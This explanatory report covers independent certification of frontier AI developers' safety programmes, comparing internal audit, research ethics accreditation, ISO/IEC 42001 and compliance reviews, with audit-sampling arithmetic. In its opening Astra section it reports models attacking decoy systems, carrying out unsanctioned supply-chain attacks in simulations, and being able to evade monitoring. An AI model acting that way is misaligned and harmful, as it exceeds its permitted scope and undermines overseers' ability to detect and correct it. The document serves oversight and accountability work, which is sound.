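# Independent certification of AI developers' internal safety programmes

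## What is certified, who certifies it, and who relies on the result

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ teams to find, limit and report the dangers of those models. A safety programme consists of such a team, called a safety unit, and the policies, records, tests and decision rights through which it works. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation, unit or product meets stated requirements. Outside bodies have certified in-house safety and compliance units in aviation, medicine and finance for decades, and some researchers and legislators now want something similar for frontier developers.

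### A model judged fit for release

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra had reached the level of hacking ability that it ranks as Critical. With the right tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without anyone guiding the individual steps. In the announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also said it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It released Astra two days later.

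The announcement does not name the people who reached that judgement, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the process. It is a safety framework, a frontier developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads both and may recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it decides a release warrants them. The company therefore sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and grades the results. It can also change the rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*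 (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

OpenAI published evidence that outsiders can use to judge the verdict, some of it unflattering. In one experiment, its staff planted decoy targets beside very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also conceded in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, that models of Astra's class could evade some of the company's monitoring under adversarial conditions.

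On 28 September AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's decoy test had suggested an improvement over those models. Both results may be right, since the two teams looked at different behaviour in different settings. On 9 September OpenAI had added a caution to its technical account of the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A customer who relied on the 1 September announcement would have read about the decoy test but not the caution or AISI's result, which came later.

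### The three layers

A certification scheme adds two layers of oversight above the safety unit. The certifier reviews the unit's work and issues the certificate. A second body checks whether the certifier is competent and impartial, and can withdraw its accreditation if it is not. American financial reporting has the same structure. A company's own accountants prepare the books, an audit firm examines them, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar body for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

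Each layer exists because people doubt the one beneath it. Outsiders doubt a safety unit that reports to the people who want to ship the product, so they turn to a certifier. Because the developer may be paying the certifier, they also want an overseer. The chain usually ends with a public authority, simply because it can impose penalties and is politically accountable. In AI, internal safety units are well established, the certifiers are a small group of non-profits, firms and government institutes, and oversight of those certifiers barely exists. California made a start on it in September 2026, when the governor signed a law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported.

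### A product, a system, or a unit

Three quite different things can carry a certificate, and people who see the certificate often do not know which they are looking at.

Product certification is the oldest and simplest kind. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces one line of it to 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of a family of German inspection bodies that now also cover cars and medical devices. An inspector who passes a boiler vouches for that boiler, but the pass is poor evidence about the factory that made it, because a careless factory also makes sound boilers, perhaps most of the time. AI developers also keep changing their models and the software around them, and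 Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

A management-system certificate covers whether an organisation has written procedures, follows them, keeps records and corrects its faults. If an outside body had certified OpenAI's release process for Astra, it would have confirmed that the capability and safeguard reports existed, that the Safety Advisory Group had read them and recorded its reasons, and that the right people had made the decision. One hopes that a sound process makes a bad product less likely, but the certifier does not examine the product, so the model could still behave as it did in AISI's simulations even if every step had been followed.

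The third possibility is to recognise a unit as competent to judge its own company's products. An outside body examines the unit's people, methods and independence, then accepts the unit's findings instead of making its own. Aviation regulators do this through delegated authority, which allows a manufacturer's staff to make findings on the regulator's behalf. Boeing's staff had such authority over much of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the MAX that delegation creates dangerous conflicts of interest, since commercial pressure can override safety concerns. Recognising the unit as competent had not settled whether Boeing's engineers could act on their expertise when it conflicted with the delivery schedule for this aircraft.

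Certifying a safety programme means certifying a system or a unit, but most outside assessment of frontier AI so far concerns the product. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that assessors concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave, and seldom looked at risk governance or safety culture. A developer can therefore have many favourable model test results even if no one has examined its safety unit.

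### Kinds of review, and degrees of confidence

Standards bodies classify reviews by the reviewer's relation to what is being reviewed. In a first-party review, an organisation examines itself, as the Safety Advisory Group does when it reviews a new model. In a second-party review, a customer or someone acting for a customer examines the supplier, as when a bank sends its own engineers to question a software company. A third-party reviewer is neither the seller nor the buyer. Some reviews do not fit neatly into these categories. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems, and although each was an outsider to the other, neither was disinterested because they are competitors.

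An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria, whoever performs it, and it may produce only a list of findings. In certification, an outside body also formally attests that the requirements are met. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. In medicine and research ethics, the word also refers to the certificate itself, so an "accredited" hospital is what other industries would call a certified one. Much outside work on AI stops well short of certification. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first real audits in the field, but it was a critical reading of one company document and did not lead to a certificate.

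Reviews also differ in how sure the reviewer claims to be. Accountants distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the reviewer mostly asks questions and checks whether the answers are consistent, then reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer tests the underlying evidence until the risk of a wrong conclusion is low, then reports that, in the reviewer's opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, and the reviewer can miss a clever fraud. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-step scale for AI, the AI Assurance Levels, in which a reviewer can rule out material deception by the company only at the top level.

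### Why the buyer cannot simply look

Buyers can judge the quality of most goods by inspecting or using them. Economists call the exceptions credence goods, and safety work at a frontier developer is close to a pure case because the events it is meant to prevent are rare. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", by which the company means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. No such harm has happened yet, but that is very weak evidence that the safety work is effective.

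A customer learns little about how careful a developer is from a year without a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer runs a 1 per cent risk of a disaster each year and a careless one 5 per cent, and that the customer initially thinks it equally likely to be dealing with either. After one year without a disaster, the customer should put the probability of "careful" at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51 per cent. After ten such years the probability is still only about 60 per cent, and by then the customer has already built its business on the product.

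Outsiders also cannot watch the work being done. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and passed areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and had research leaders for each area of risk who all reported to the head of safety. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. But the public cannot judge how good a safety team is if it cannot establish whether the team exists.

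So buyers rely on signals, which the seller has an incentive to make flattering. A careless developer can publish the same assurances as a careful one without paying for the work behind them. Brundage and colleagues call the likely result adverse selection, in which the responsible firm bears higher costs, gets no credit for them, and falls behind its competitors. A certificate helps if and only if careless developers find it harder to obtain than careful ones do, since buyers learn nothing from a certificate that every developer gets.

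Some parties who rely on certificates have more leverage over developers than others. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage expects large corporate customers to demand audits as a condition of purchase, and insurers to demand them as a condition of cover. Both can refuse to deal with a developer that won't be audited, but members of the public mostly cannot. A person whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack bought nothing from the developer and had no chance to read the certificate, so this person most needs the certifier to have been strict.

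### The argument for outside review

Brundage led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. The paper he wrote with colleagues from some two dozen organisations makes the fullest case for them. It starts with two weaknesses of self-assessment. First, a developer's staff may not foresee all the ways their system can do harm outside the company, and a close-knit team tends to suppress doubts. Second, the company is racing to release its system, which puts pressure on the safety unit to narrow its questions or sign off early. Better staff might fix the first weakness but not the second, because the pressure comes from the unit's position in the company.

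Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, supervised by public authorities, examine developers' confidential material and report on it credibly. They think full publication would not work, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret, such as those that would help someone defeat the safeguards, and most readers could not interpret them. They would also rather not concentrate all oversight in one institution. Governments could do the audits in principle, but most struggle to hire and retain the necessary experts and to keep up with the industry. Private auditors would also see inside several companies and could carry good practice from one to another.

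The paper's criticism of self-assessment is hard to dispute. British and American government testers identified safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which is some direct evidence for outside testing of models, but not yet for certifying safety programmes. The paper acknowledges that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, did not exist when it was written. It otherwise argues from other industries, and reports their failures as well as their successes. The argument does not depend on its authors' motives, but readers should know that several of them work for bodies that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, and that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account.

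### The worry about false confidence

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks a market in certificates could leave the public worse off. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he criticises a proposal under which government-licensed private bodies would certify developers, who would gain some protection from liability in return. He compares these bodies to the credit-rating agencies, which also had government recognition. Before 2008, the agencies gave their top rating to packages of loans that did not deserve it, because a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its business to another. Scholl thinks AI may be worse in one respect. Buyers of a building want strict fire inspection because they could be hurt in a fire, but some buyers of AI may be content with a lenient certifier because much of the harm would fall on other people.

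The rating agencies had reason to be lenient, but even an entirely honest reviewer faces a problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the test settings. Changing who pays the reviewer will not fix this. Making reviews a legal requirement may create another problem. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum.

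Brundage and colleagues recognise these dangers and propose that auditors disclose financial ties and state plainly how much assurance a review gives. The disclosure is worth having, but it is less certain that readers will understand the statements about assurance. Financial auditors have standard wording for what they do and do not promise, yet Brundage and colleagues observe that much of the public still believes a clean audit means there was no fraud.

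The objection would be decisive if people were wary without certification, but many customers already act on the developer's own word. A certificate does net harm when it reduces people's caution more than the review behind it justifies, and that depends a good deal on what the reviewer must publish. A certificate consisting only of the word "pass" would omit limits like those AISI disclosed in the Astra system card. AISI reported on how easily overseers could follow the model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour, but added that its testing time had been short, that it had not completed its tests of the model acting as an agent, and that it made no claim about the overall question.

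## What a safety unit must show to be certified

Safety units at AI developers are fairly new, but companies, universities and hospitals have long employed people to find fault with work that their employer wants to finish. Internal auditors and research ethics boards both do this, and outsiders review both against published criteria. These criteria concern the standing of the auditors or board within the organisation much more than whether their individual judgements are right.

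### Internal audit departments

An internal audit department checks whether the rest of its organisation is keeping risks under control and reports its findings to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, sets the rules for these departments in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). According to IIA Belgium's *Quality Assessment eBook*, the standards took effect for quality assessments in January 2025.

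At least once every five years, an independent outsider must assess the department. One member of the assessment team must be a Certified Internal Auditor, which is the IIA's own qualification. The IIA recommends, but does not require, that assessors have run an audit department and know the industry. A department may instead assess itself and have a qualified outsider validate the result. Either way, the board should receive the complete results directly from the assessor, which makes it harder for the head of the department to soften them.

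Assessors from another department of the same organisation, or from its parent company, do not count as independent. Two organisations may not assess each other, though three or more may do so in rotation. This rule would disqualify the exchange of assessments between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Assessors rate the department on each of 15 principles as Full Achievement, General Achievement, Partial Achievement or Does Not Achieve. For the top overall rating, *Factsheet Quality Pre Assessment 2026* (2026) sets a target of full achievement of all 15 principles and full conformity with each of 52 standards. The IIA's *Insights to Quality* (2025) describes a department with the lowest rating, "Not Effective", as one that has no consistent processes, mostly reacts to events and fails on every principle. The board learns more from a graded scale than from a bare pass, since a department can be adequate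 overall and still weak on, say, independence.

### Research ethics boards

Universities and hospitals that do research on people have ethics boards (called institutional review boards in the US) that decide whether each study may go ahead. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) reviews the whole programme around the board, including the researchers and the officials in charge.

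AAHRPP's *List of Standards and Elements* requires the organisation to give the programme enough resources and put it under an official with "sufficient standing, authority, and independence". Researchers must have a way to raise concerns. The ethics review board must include at least one person from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, consists of company leaders. The organisation must also keep competing business interests out of ethics review. The University of Florida's *Undue Influence of the HRPP*, for example, bars staff responsible for business development from sitting on the board or discussing their work with its members. Some industries go further and put the unit in a separate legal entity.

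AAHRPP's *Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* advises that a board of this kind should be able to approve a study, demand changes, refuse it, or later suspend or end its approval. Under the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Authority of the IRB*, a senior official may overturn the board's approval of a study but may not approve a study that the board has not approved, so management can be more cautious than the board but not less. OpenAI's published framework puts no such restriction on the company's leadership.

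AAHRPP grants Full Accreditation for three years to an organisation that meets all the standards, and renewals last five years. An organisation with only minor faults, none of them breaches of regulation, may receive Qualified Accreditation while it corrects them. AAHRPP can also put an organisation on probation.

### What the two schemes have in common

Both schemes start with a written mandate. The IIA calls it a charter and wants the board of directors to approve it. AAHRPP asks for written rules on which activities the programme oversees. These rules matter because managers can avoid oversight by classifying their project as something outside the programme's remit. A developer's safety unit would need a mandate that states, among other things, whether it reviews models that only the company's own staff use.

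The IIA has stricter requirements for reporting lines than AAHRPP. The head of internal audit answers to the board, which authorises his or her appointment and removal. The head must also confirm to the board every year that the department is still independent, and commonly reports to the chief executive on administrative matters. AAHRPP requires an official with enough authority and an ethics board that functions independently of other departments, but it does not prescribe a reporting line to the board of directors.

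Neither scheme sets a minimum budget. AAHRPP requires "sufficient" resources, which leaves the judgement to its reviewers. The IIA requires the head of audit to compare the department's resources with its plan and tell the board how any shortfall will affect the work. This at least creates a record, so the board cannot later claim it was not warned. The schemes are similarly general about competence. Both expect qualified leaders and staff, and AAHRPP also requires people with the relevant expertise to review each study.

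The IIA is stricter about access than about any other criterion. It says internal auditors should have unrestricted access to data, records, staff and premises, and it counts even a manager's delay in handing over information as interference. Ethics boards have narrower but still substantial rights. Nebraska's board, for example, may read a study's files and watch the research.

The schemes differ most over the power to stop work, which an ethics board has and an internal audit department lacks. An auditor who disagrees with management takes the matter to the board of directors, which decides. This is for good reason, since auditors who could halt a project would share responsibility for it and later have to audit their own decision. The Institute of Internal Auditors considers that an impairment of independence.

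Finally, both schemes require someone to check that faults are corrected. Internal auditors must confirm that managers have carried out the agreed actions, and the board monitors how the audit department corrects its own faults after an external assessment. AAHRPP requires written procedures for dealing with non-compliance and protecting research participants in the meantime.

An AI safety unit that must approve each release resembles an ethics board, and should have the power to refuse. Because it takes part in the approval process, it is badly placed to audit that process, so a developer that wants both approval and auditing needs a second team for the audits.

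### A certificate for the management system

The certificate that AI companies can most easily get today requires less. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers and adopts an AI policy. It assesses the risks and possible effects on people, chooses controls to address them, and justifies omitting any control listed in an annex to the standard. It must also audit itself, report the results to senior management and correct any failures to meet the requirements. An outside certifier checks that all this happens, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certifiers.

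In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division announced a certificate covering four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. Certificates of this type normally last three years, with yearly checks, so both should still be valid unless the certifier has withdrawn them.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the activities named in its scope statement. A certificate for how a company manages a cloud service is no evidence about how a developer trained the model behind it. Even within its scope, the certificate does not mean that any model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the certifier checks whether it applied them. The standard also does not require an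 independent unit that can block a release, so a developer could hold the certificate while its safety unit lacked the authority that AAHRPP expects of any hospital's ethics board.

The certifiers' experience is a further limitation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that the specialist firms offering audits against ISO/IEC 42001 usually work with companies that build applications on top of AI models, and have less experience with frontier models.

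### Checking a developer against its own promises

Homewood and colleagues propose a compliance review, which fits frontier developers more closely. An outsider would check whether the company keeps the promises in its own safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, an assessment of whether those promises would be enough to control the danger. By May 2025, two companies, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

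The reviewer first has to make the framework measurable. The cheapest method is to grade each promise as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. The results are easy to understand, but two reviewers could read the same promise differently. The reviewer can instead break each promise down into controls (policies, procedures or technical measures that change a risk) and test a random selection of them. Finance and technology companies already use this second method, and Homewood and colleagues prefer it for any review beyond the most basic.

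A reviewer can also grade processes by their maturity. For a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, a company at the lowest of five levels makes few forecasts or none. At the third level, which is often the target, it consistently follows a fully described procedure and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At the fifth, its forecasters perform as well as the best in the world, and a reviewer can recalculate their scores. The levels give the company a direction for improvement, but Homewood and colleagues think they go beyond what a compliance review needs, since the company would have to define several levels when only one counts as compliance.

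The paper lets companies choose how ambitious the review should be. In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and other high-level documents, and the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place. The "comprehensive" version adds technical experts, staff interviews, system logs and tests of the models. Homewood and colleagues accept that high-level documents alone give limited assurance of compliance, but they present the minimalist version as a reasonable first step. It may be a good way to get companies started, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate because it mostly establishes that the company has described its safety programme.

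The comprehensive version is also less strict than its name suggests. A company that fails the review would delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complied in "key areas" it had chosen beforehand. The paper considers requiring compliance in every area before such actions, but leaves this out of all three proposed versions because of the cost and the loss of flexibility.

More seriously, a company can pass by promising little. A developer that makes ten demanding promises and keeps nine has a nonconformity on its record, while one that makes two easy promises and keeps both gets a clean report. Vague promises have the same effect. Anthropic's framework at the time stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and no conduct could breach that sentence. Homewood and colleagues recognise the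 danger of box-ticking and recommend that companies replace optional clauses with conditions that trigger a definite action, and that reviewers list the promises too vague to test. Both ideas are sensible, but a voluntary review gives the company no particular reason to adopt the first, and some reason to avoid it.

### How much the frameworks promise

Someone therefore has to grade the promises in developers' safety frameworks as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It includes the supporting quotations and reasoning for every score so that readers can check it.

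Scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that kept every promise in a framework near the median would pass a compliance review with no faults, but it would have committed to less than a fifth of what Stelling and colleagues looked for.

The frameworks were particularly weak on the criteria that the IIA and AAHRPP care about most. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. It was often unclear who made the final decision on a release or could veto it. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A compliance review would not catch this, because the reviewer checks the company against the version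 in force.

These scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded documents, which may omit careful work a company does or describe work it neglects. The scoring also involves judgement, and a different team with different weights would produce different percentages. The benchmark comes from earlier research led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the paper. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the ranking may already be out of date.

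The comparison among the companies is probably the more robust finding. A developer that had adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest for risk governance, where the combined best practice scored 75 per cent against a median of 20. Risk governance concerns who decides, who checks and who reports to whom. A company can settle these questions without any advance in the science of AI, and it is hard to argue that a commitment is impractical when a competitor has already made it.

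### An internal audit function for AI developers

Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 that frontier developers should set up internal audit departments. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal team that would report to the board and check the safety programme. The safety unit would still test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the auditors would check whether the tests were valid, whether the results reached the people who decided on the release, and whether those people followed the rules.

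Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. An audit of the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of the model's files against theft, stay valid longer. Audits of governance, meaning who may approve, escalate or override, are the cheapest and stay valid longest. These rankings are reasoned estimates, not measurements. They suggest where a new audit department might begin, but a developer with limited funds might be tempted to stop at governance because those audits would cause it the least trouble.

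For staffing, the paper favours a senior auditor employed by the company who brings in outside specialists as needed. An employee can see secrets that the company would not show to an outside firm, and the specialists add technical skill and some credibility. Schuett identified the auditor's independence as a difficulty in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. Reporting to the board does little to protect that independence if the board defers to the founder.

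The IIA's timetable would also need to change. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. At that rate, more than three come out between annual audits, and about sixteen in the five years that the IIA allows between external assessments. The department being assessed would probably have changed its methods several times in those five years. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking fast-changing controls frequently and governance less often.

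The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to assign responsibility for giving the board assurance about risk management, but it doesn't specify whether an internal audit department should provide that assurance. Like Brundage and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers yet covered governance. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence that it covered compliance with safety frameworks.

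### Rules on paper and rules in use

All these reviews depend on auditors' distinction between a control's design and its operation. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose if everyone followed it. It operates if people did follow it throughout the period under review. A control can meet one of these conditions without the other, and researchers have studied organisations in other industries that comply mainly on paper.

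Homewood and colleagues give a mock example that shows both possibilities. Its five controls are meant to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. The company appoints two people to monitor the safety case, gives the on-call engineer a procedure for escalating incidents, sorts user feedback, reviews possible threats every quarter, and holds a meeting about the safety case after each release. A reviewer could find all five controls in the company's documents and later discover that staff had skipped two of the quarterly reviews, which would be a failure of operation. The design also has a weakness. None of the controls, as listed, requires anyone to rewrite the safety case when it is wrong, so staff could carry out every step and still rely on an argument that no longer held.

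AAHRPP assesses an organisation's written policies before its practice. Reviewers read the policies and ask for changes until they meet the standards. Visitors then interview staff and examine records, generally for two to four days, to see whether practice matches. In one recent case, the documents took much more time than the visit. The University of Michigan's *AAHRPP Accreditation* reports that the university applied in June 2025, responded to the review of its documents in December, and received the visitors for two days in February 2026.

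The table below applies the distinction to an AI developer's safety unit and gives the evidence a certifier could reasonably demand for each of five criteria. Four of the criteria appear in some form in both schemes. The fifth, the power to stop a release, comes only from the ethics boards.

| Criterion | Evidence that the control is well designed | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | A charter, approved by the board, that gives the head of the unit direct access to the board and makes his or her dismissal a matter for the board | Minutes of meetings between the head and the board without executives present, with the reports discussed there |
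| Budget | A plan of the staff and computing time needed for the year's tests, compared with what the unit has | Actual spending, a list of tests that the unit shortened or dropped, and the board's response |
| Access to records | A rule that opens unreleased models, test results and incident reports to the unit | System logs, and a register of requests with the date of each answer and the reason for each refusal |
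| Power to stop a release | A release procedure that requires the unit's approval and names anyone who may overrule it | Dated approvals for a sample of releases, set against the dates when people began using the models, and a record of every refusal and override |
| Follow-up of findings | A procedure that gives each finding an owner and a deadline, and sends overdue ones to the board | The register of findings, with new test results for a sample of those marked as closed |

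A competent lawyer could write most of the documents in the middle column in a few weeks without any contact with the safety unit. The records in the right-hand column take months to accumulate and are harder to fake, because they have to agree with one another and with records that other departments keep. For example, if customers began using a model the day before the unit approved it, the unit's approval date will conflict with the release date in other departments' records.

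The power to stop a release is the hardest of the five to verify. A unit that has never refused a release may have had no reason to, or its staff may have learned that refusing would end their careers, and the approvals would look the same in both cases. A certifier can look for milder signs of authority, such as releases that the unit delayed or approved only on conditions, and can ask staff privately how the last serious disagreement ended. It could also ask for a drill in which the unit orders engineers to halt a model already in limited use, and time how long they take to comply.

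## How a review is carried out and how much it can detect

Approval dates, override records and board minutes are good evidence of how a safety unit works, but auditors have to get them from the company and have time to read only some. The certificate's value therefore depends on how long the auditors stay, who chooses the records they read, and whether anything has changed since they left.

### From application to certificate

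Certifiers of management systems follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The Philippine Accreditation Bureau, which accredits certifiers, has turned the standard's clauses into questions in *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021). A company first submits an application naming the activities and sites it wants certified and any relevant work it has outsourced. It must also disclose anyone who advised it on its management system, because a certifier that had sold it the advice would be reviewing its own work. The certifier sets the audit's scope after discussing it with the company.

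The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and check that it is ready for a full audit, including whether it has been auditing itself. They warn the company of any weakness they might record as a nonconformity in stage 2, so that it can fix the problem first. In stage 2, they visit the company and check whether staff do what the documents prescribe by interviewing them, watching them work and reading records.

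When the auditors find a failure, they write down which requirement the company breached and the evidence for it. They are not allowed to suggest a cause or a remedy, so the company has to work those out itself. A failure is a major nonconformity if it casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, and a minor one if it is a lapse in a system that otherwise works. At an AI developer, a late quarterly review would probably be minor, and releasing a model without the required approval would be major.

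A company can receive its certificate with minor nonconformities outstanding, provided the certifier accepts its plan for correcting them. It must correct any major nonconformity first, and the certifier must verify that the correction worked. If the certifier cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

The auditors only make a recommendation, and someone else at the certifier decides. This gives some protection against an auditor who has become friendly with the client. But the person deciding works for the same certifier and depends largely on what the auditors chose to write down.

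### How many days the auditors get

Certifiers work out the length of an audit mainly from the number of people whose work it covers. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a worldwide association of accreditation bodies, publishes the tables for quality, environmental and workplace-safety audits in *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023). A quality audit covering 100 people starts at seven auditor days, normally of eight hours each. The certifier then adds time for complications such as high-risk work, or subtracts up to 30 per cent for reasons such as a mature management system. It should normally spend at least 80 per cent of the time on the audit itself, and may not reduce the number of days by scheduling longer ones.

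AI audits get more auditor time. According to *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, the companion standard ISO/IEC 42006 allots 12 auditor days for 100 people at a company that designs, develops, tests and deploys AI systems. It allots 16 days if the company has several roles, such as producing AI and also using other firms' systems. For the audits that IAF covers, each year's surveillance takes about a third as long as the initial audit, and recertification takes about two thirds as long. If the same proportions held for AI, the company allotted 12 days would have four days of surveillance in each of the next two years and eight days of recertification in the third.

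Headcount is a crude guide to how much there is to examine. A quality audit covering 5,000 people starts at 19 days, or less than two minutes per person. IAF also lists a high level of automation as a reason for shortening quality and environmental audits. That makes sense for a bottling plant, where the machine does the same thing all day. It would be a mistake at a developer that had handed part of its safety testing to AI agents, because replacing ten testers with software reduces the headcount, but the auditors still need to find out whether the tests are any good.

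Time spent by technical experts who accompany the auditors does not count towards the total audit time. The *Assessment Checklist* treats these experts as advisers, who may not act as auditors and must have an auditor with them. At a frontier developer, the expert may be the only person on the audit team who can tell a good test of dangerous capabilities from a poor one.

### Keeping and losing the certificate

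The certificate lasts three years from the certification decision, and the first of the yearly surveillance visits must take place within 12 months of that decision. On these visits the auditors check the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, the corrections it promised and a representative part of everything else. In the third year they re-examine the whole system. The company must also tell the certifier without delay about major changes to its ownership, organisation or management system, such as breaking up its safety unit.

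Independent review of the lead auditor's findings becomes weaker after the initial certification. After a surveillance visit, the certifier can keep the certificate in force based on the lead auditor's conclusion, without a separate decision, unless the auditor reports a major nonconformity or something else that might justify suspension. The lead auditor can therefore keep a fault from independent review by grading it as minor.

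A certifier suspends the certificate of a company that persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or refuses the visits. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the company has not solved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. Narrowing removes the failed activity from the certificate but keeps the rest certified, so a customer who checks only that a certificate exists may not notice the change.

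Some certifiers have tried issuing one-year certificates to make sure clients paid for the next visit and to reduce misuse of three-year certificates. European Accreditation ruled in March 2026 that this was inconsistent with the three-year cycle. One-year certificates might still suit AI well, and the *Assessment Checklist* notes that an industry's own certification scheme may set a different cycle.

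### What a sample can miss

Auditors with 12 days cannot read every record, so they take a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of a developer's safety decisions broke its rules, and that the auditor picks *n* decisions at random from a long list. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of landing on a decision that followed the rules. The chance that the auditor finds no violation at all is therefore:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

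If 2 per cent of the decisions broke the rules and the auditor reads 60, the chance of finding none is 0.98^60, or about 30 per cent. If 5 per cent broke them, the chance is about 5 per cent. A clean sample of 60 is thus decent evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the decisions broke the rules, but weak evidence that fewer than 2 per cent did. The auditor would have to read 149 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation when the rate is 2 per cent, and 299 when it is 1 per cent.

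A sample is slightly more likely to include a violation when the full list of decisions is short. If the developer made only 200 decisions and four broke the rules, a sample of 60 would miss all four about 24 per cent of the time. But the formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If 5 per cent of decisions broke the rules and the auditor recognised only half of the violations sampled, the chance of finding none would rise from 5 to 22 per cent.

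In AI safety, a few decisions matter far more than the rest. If there is one reckless release among 1,000 routine decisions, a random sample of 60 has a 6 per cent chance of including it. Auditors can instead read the whole file on every major release, since there are only a few each year, and sample the smaller decisions, such as changes to a filter or grants of special access.

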